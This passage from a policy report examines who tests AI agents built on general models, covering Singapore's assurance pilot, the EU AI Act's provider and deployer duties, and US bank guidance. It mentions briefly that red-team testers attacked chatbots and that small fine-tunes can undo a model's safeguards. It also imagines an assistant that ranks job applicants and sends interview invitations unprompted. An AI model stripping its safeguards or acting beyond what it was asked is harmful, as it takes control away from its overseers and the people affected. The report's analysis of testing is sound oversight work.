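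The deployers were also volunteers, and companies that let outsiders test their software are probably more careful than average. Many pairs spent only 50 to 100 hours on the work, over two to four weeks. That was enough to find some weaknesses but left little time to fix them and test again.

### Looking for abilities that nobody intended

Each deployer began by choosing the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccuracy was the most common choice, followed by breaking rules specific to the application and producing unsafe content. This makes sensible use of limited time, but it directs testers towards problems the deployer has already thought of. None of the main report's eight risk categories is about applications having abilities their deployers never intended.

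Some tests came close to checking for unexpected abilities. Vulcan attacked the manufacturer's chatbot to look for harmful answers, and Verify AI asked questions that its insurer's document didn't cover. But these tests mainly checked whether the application would break its rules or make mistakes. A chatbot could follow every rule and still have an unexpected ability, such as working out an unpublished manufacturing step from details in five separate specifications.

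Vulcan could have tested whether the internal documents gave the manufacturer's bot new abilities. As SkillsBench did, it could have given the bot difficult engineering tasks with and without the documents, including some tasks well outside the bot's job. The manufacturer could then have decided which employees should have access to any added abilities.

This kind of test isn't worth doing for every application. The road-safety chatbot accepts only 300 characters at a time and stops after ten questions, so it's unlikely to have a dangerous undiscovered ability. The test is more worthwhile for an agent that can search a large technical archive and run code, but few of the pilot's applications were anything like that.

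### What deployers do by themselves

Between February and May 2025, while the pilot was running, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026, *Results-Actionability Gap*) interviewed 19 practitioners who test such products without this kind of help. Most of them built products on existing models, in fields such as healthcare, law and education.

Twelve of the 19 practitioners said they started with "vibe checks", trying the product to see whether the answers felt right. Seventeen collected feedback from users and 15 worked with experts. Only three actively used language models as judges, a far smaller share than in the pilot, probably in large part because the pilot's testers specialise in automated testing. But the two groups agreed about standard benchmarks. None of the practitioners ran a full benchmark suite on a finished product, and one called such tests "bordering on useless".

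Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary response to unpredictable models. Teams can also use them to work out what to measure. One practitioner, for example, noted what he liked and disliked in a model's answers and turned those reactions into marking criteria.

Watching users can also reveal behaviour that nobody planned. A researcher working on a voice system for cars described sessions in which the model did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff saw a bug, but the user was delighted and said the system had done what they wanted. A test that compared the response with an expected one would have recorded a failure.

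The gap in the paper's title is between knowing that a product gives bad answers and knowing how to improve it. Suppose a company's assistant misstates how much parental leave employees get. The search may have missed the current policy, the prompt may have included an instruction to leave out exceptions, or the model may have misinterpreted the policy. Each cause needs a different fix, but a score for the final answer doesn't identify the cause.

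SoftServe and QuantPi partly solved this problem by testing separate steps. Verify AI couldn't do this because it saw only the chatbot's final answers and didn't know which passages the search had found or even which model the insurer was using. It reported that diagnosing the chatbot's failures was slow and uncertain. So an outside tester may not help a deployer fix its product unless the tester can see how the product works internally.

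A sample of 19 people recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences can't show how common these practices are. But larger companies seem to have similar difficulties. Van der Maden and colleagues cite Nahar and colleagues' study of Microsoft teams, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort and only 36.3% of teams had proper ways to evaluate their products.

### After the pilot

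Singapore launched a continuing version of the pilot, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The sandbox still pairs deployers with specialist testers. In one case, *Jingjai*, Vulcan tested an assistant that gives employees insurance information. It looked for data leaks, unsafe content and vulnerability to attack in several languages, including Thai, so Vulcan now seems to check elsewhere for the problem it found at the manufacturer.

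IMDA also developed a testing starter kit, which EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* describes as voluntary guidelines. The 2025 consultation version covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and attacks. These are good basic checks for most deployers, but neither they nor the pilot's categories include a search for unintended abilities.

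AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) covers an accreditation programme for testers and an updated governance framework for agents. Participants in the pilot had asked for accreditation, and for standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. Without these, a deployer can't easily tell whether a good report reflects a reliable application or a lenient tester.

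The recap also lists newer pairings, including a legal research tool at the Singapore Academy of Law, a hiring agent, and an accounting application that uses autonomous agents. The pilot's main report argues that testers of agents have to inspect the intermediate steps as well as the result. For example, an accounting agent might put two payments in the wrong accounts and still produce a correct balance because the errors cancel out.

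## Who the law makes responsible for testing the finished agent

Unlike Singapore's voluntary pilot, the European Union's AI Act makes some testing compulsory. The Act came into force in 2024 and divides the work among companies that make general models, companies that build systems on them, and companies that use those systems. Its duties apply in stages, and in July 2026 the EU amended several of them in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

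Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, a "provider" is an organisation that develops a model or an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of GPT-6 Astra. A bank that builds an agent on Astra for its own staff is probably the provider of that agent. It is also the agent's "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. How much the bank has to do depends mostly on whether the Act classes the agent's purpose as high-risk.

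### What model providers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four main duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including how it tested the model and the results, and give this to the authorities on request. It must give a second set of documents to companies that want to build systems on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free, open-source models can skip both sets of documents unless the model is in the most capable class.

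The second set matters most to anyone building an agent, because it should give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the set covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration requirements and training data. The list doesn't include test results, although a provider would struggle to explain a model's limitations without any. A bank could learn from these documents what kinds of input the model accepts, but not how often the model misreads the bank's own loan agreements.

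Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", have further duties. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including by attacking it. The provider must also report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, supply or use.

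Risks from "use" could include what happens when customers connect their own documents. The EU's code of practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, asks them to consider how others will later integrate the model into their systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025, copy at PPC Land, 2025) advise a provider that disputes its model's place in the top class to describe the tools and context length it expects the model to have.

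But a risk counts as systemic only if it involves serious effects, on matters such as public health or security, that can spread widely. A model that helped people make biological weapons would pose such a risk. Giving one bank's customers the wrong interest figures would be too limited a harm to count, so Article 55 doesn't oblige OpenAI to look for that mistake in an agent.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models itself, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to continue.

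Companies that build on a model can also complain to the European Commission if they think its provider has broken these rules. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the channel, which a hospital could use if a developer refused to supply the required documentation.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own files changes the model's weights, so it might have made a new model and taken on a provider's duties. The Act doesn't specify when this happens. In the Commission's view, it happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the rough test in its guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the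 original.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3×10^25 operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10^21 operations uses one ten-thousandth of the threshold. Connecting documents through retrieval uses no training compute, so connecting even a million files would bring the company no closer to it.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10^21 operations cover training on about 1.7 billion tokens, slightly more than one pass through an archive the size of McKinsey's, assuming its 3.68 million passages average 300 words. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about 17 trillion tokens, so an ordinary company is very unlikely to reach that threshold by fine-tuning on its own files.

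Developers often don't publish how much computing they used. If the company can't find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 (about 3.3×10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other. Oddly, a company that doesn't know the size of the original training run in the example has a threshold three times lower than one that does. The fine-tune still uses less than 1/3,000 of that lower threshold.

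A company that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the company would also take on the duties in Article 55 and have to notify the Commission. According to the guidelines, few modifications are currently this large. The guidelines aren't legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

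Who counts as the modifier is still somewhat uncertain. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, the developer usually keeps control of the weights, and under the guidelines that control may be a factor in deciding which of them made the change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that the division of duties between the original provider and the modifier isn't always clear, and suggests that they settle it in their contract.

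The amount of computing used to modify a model is also a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original training compute can undo a model's safeguards, as O'Brien and colleagues noted, and on SkillsBench written instructions raised scores with no training at all. The Commission justifies the threshold by saying it expects a model modified this much to have changed significantly. That may well be true, but smaller modifications could still be harmful.

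In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators are drawn to properties such as computing and model size because they are easy to define and measure, but that these are often poor proxies for harm. They recommend using such proxies sparingly.

The Commission can reasonably argue that a company that connects documents to a model is building a system around it, and the Act has separate rules for systems. If every customer that added a folder became a model provider, thousands of companies would have to document models they hadn't trained. But the rules for systems require little testing unless the system is high-risk.

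### One company and its personnel files

Suppose a company connects a general model to its staff handbook and personnel files so that employees can ask how much parental leave they have left or whether they can carry holiday into next year. Annex III of the Act doesn't list answering such questions as a high-risk use, so the Act doesn't require the company to test whether the answers are right.

The company would still be wise to test the assistant, and data-protection law applies to the files whatever the AI Act requires. Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles (2026), in *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data*, imagine an intern who tells an internal agent that he sits on the board and gets back a list of acquisition targets. They advise companies to let the AI show each employee only what that employee could already open. The model's developer couldn't check this in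 advance because it doesn't know who is allowed to read what.

Next, the personnel department starts using the same assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills, while staff still rank the candidates themselves. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, treats this as a grey area because the assistant is now close to recruitment, which is on the high-risk list, but nobody has deployed it as a recruitment tool. Schnurr points out that a low threshold here would turn many ordinary users of general assistants into providers of high-risk systems. The think tank's members include Microsoft and Apple, which have an interest in how the EU settles this, but the concern seems fair.

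Then the company builds a tool that takes a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. This case is much clearer. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. Schnurr stresses that the change of purpose is what matters here. The company may be using the same model as before, with the same weights.

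According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, such a provider's first duty is to make sure that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and testing before the system goes into use. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. Providers of recruitment tools normally carry out this assessment themselves, so the law requires them to test the finished agent but doesn't require an independent test.

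A test of the finished tool could find problems that a test of the model would miss. For example, if the personnel files show that most of the company's successful hires came from two universities, the tool might favour applicants from those universities.

The company also uses the tool, so it has a deployer's duties as well. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it controls the system's logs, it must keep them for at least six months. It must also tell employees and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If the system appears to pose a serious risk, the deployer must stop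 using it and alert the provider and the authorities.

Article 26 doesn't require a deployer to test a system before using it. If the company had bought a ranking tool and used it as the vendor intended, the vendor would have had to test it. The table compares the four situations.

| What the company does | Its position under the Act | Whether it must test before use |
|---|---|---|
| Answers staff questions about policies | No high-risk duties | No |
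| Summarises and compares CVs with a general assistant | Unclear | Unclear |
| Builds its own tool to rank applicants | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Yes |
| Uses a bought ranking tool as intended | Deployer of a high-risk system | No, the vendor must |

An agent that chooses its own steps could cross these lines by itself. Suppose a manager asks the general assistant to help fill a vacancy, and it opens the applications, ranks them and invites three people to interview. No one at the company has decided to build a ranking tool. Schnurr argues that Article 25 isn't well suited to this case because it assumes that someone has deliberately changed the system's purpose. The company could avoid much of the problem by not giving the general assistant access to job applications.

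None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Omnibus moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the EU postponed the rules so that technical standards and other support could be ready first. A company that builds a ranking tool before December 2027 can therefore use it for a while without the tests the Act will later require, although discrimination law already applies to its hiring decisions.

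### What the developer owes the new provider

When a company turns a general system into a high-risk one, the original provider is no longer responsible for that system, but the amended Article 25 requires it to help. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, describe the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing where relevant. For example, a developer that knew its model tended to lose track of candidates in long lists would have to tell the company building the ranking tool.

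The original provider owes none of this help, however, if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a developer could put a sentence saying so in its standard terms. A company that ignored the sentence would still become the provider of its ranking tool, and would have to show that the tool complied without the developer's help. This exception is easier to justify for a small developer that can't support hundreds of different uses than for a large one that wants the business of recruiters and banks.

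Another paragraph of Article 25 may reduce this problem, because it contains no similar exception. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. This covers general-purpose models even if they are open-source. But it doesn't oblige a developer to accept a customer who wants to build a high-risk system.

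### Changes to a system that someone has already tested

Added data does matter under the Act when a system already has a conformity assessment. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool that a vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then gives it performance reviews and attendance records to evaluate existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the original assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they would probably count as a "substantial modification", which would make the retailer the provider of the modified system.

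Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it each year on recent applications, or lower the score needed to get onto the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying general model with a newer one. Each change could affect who gets an interview, but it isn't clear how many would require a new assessment. That depends partly on which changes the vendor foresaw in the original assessment, so a vendor can reduce later work by defining the system's purpose broadly at the start.

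Testing each part separately can also miss a fault in the whole. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first vendor updates its system on newer patient data, and its estimates improve. The alarms may then work worse, because the second vendor tested them with the old estimates. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, and only the hospital runs the two systems together.

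A company that connects new documents to a general assistant has no earlier assessment to compare the result with. Schnurr notes that the rules on substantial modification are therefore hard to apply to general-purpose systems. The retailer could need a new assessment if it added the same attendance records to a ranking tool, but not if it added them to an assistant that answers questions about holidays.

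### Banks and state law in the United States

American bank supervisors have traditionally made the organisation that uses a model responsible for testing it. Under guidance from 2011, they expected a bank to validate the models it relied on, including those it bought. Validation means checking that a model's method suits the job and comparing its estimates with what happened. For example, a bank that bought a credit-scoring model would compare the model's predicted defaults with the actual defaults among its own borrowers, because the vendor's results for other banks' borrowers wouldn't be enough.

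The three main federal bank regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the new version, which still discusses how to validate bought products but excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The new guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but can still do so if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

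The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not an agent that reads the loan application and recommends a decision. It doesn't cover Morgan Stanley's tool for old code either. Even without the exclusion, that tool might not have counted as a model, because the regulators' definition covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, and the tool mostly writes descriptions of programs.

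American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the regulators left these systems out because the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers must work out many of the details themselves. Both seem right. The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI, which may lead to new guidance.

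The idea behind validation could still work for agents, though it would take more effort. A credit model produces a number the bank can later compare with a repayment record, but an agent may produce a page of advice with no single correct version. SoftServe dealt with this at Changi General Hospital by breaking each summary into facts that specialists could mark. A bank could do the same with the income, debts and conditions an agent extracts from a loan file.

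State laws vary in which companies they cover. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of large developers. A hospital in Illinois would be unwise to treat a developer's clean audit as a test of the hospital's own agent, unless the auditor also examined that agent and its documents.

Lawmakers also sometimes write rules for one kind of AI and apply them to another. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill, HB 60, that would require disclosure of a dataset's sources or owners and the factors in the data that produce an output. A bank could do this for a credit model with 20 inputs. It would be much harder for a general model trained on much of the web, although the bank could at least disclose which of its own documents the agent had retrieved.

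### Whether the developer or the deployer should do the testing

The deployer knows what the agent is for and usually knows best what a correct answer looks like. It also controls the documents, prompts and permissions, and can change them without telling the developer. Wang and colleagues argue on similar grounds that regulation should target uses and their effects, because a general model has no single task to test. A company that builds a ranking tool has chosen a task, so it can test the tool on past applications in a way the model's developer could not.

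Developers understand the model and can change it, and there are far fewer of them than deployers. If a model tends to ignore exceptions in long documents, one developer can find the fault and fix it for every customer, whereas thousands of deployers would each have to find it and work around it. Many deployers would do this badly. Most of the pairs in Singapore's pilot had trouble producing suitable test data even with specialist help, and a small employer is unlikely to do better alone.

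It seems best to require the deployer to test the finished agent and the developer to supply what the deployer needs to test it well. The amended Article 25 comes close to this for high-risk systems, apart from the exception that lets developers opt out. It could also help to have vendors in the middle of the chain share information, because a vendor that builds a product on someone else's model may know more about its failures than either the developer or the final customer.

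This division works less well for abilities that nobody intended. Suppose a chemical company connects an agent to its research archive to help staff find old reports, and the agent can also work out a hazardous procedure from several of them. Searching a company's reports isn't a high-risk use under Annex III, so the company doesn't have to test for this. The model's provider has to assess severe risks from the model's use, but it doesn't have the archive. Both companies could comply with the Act without either finding out what the agent can do.
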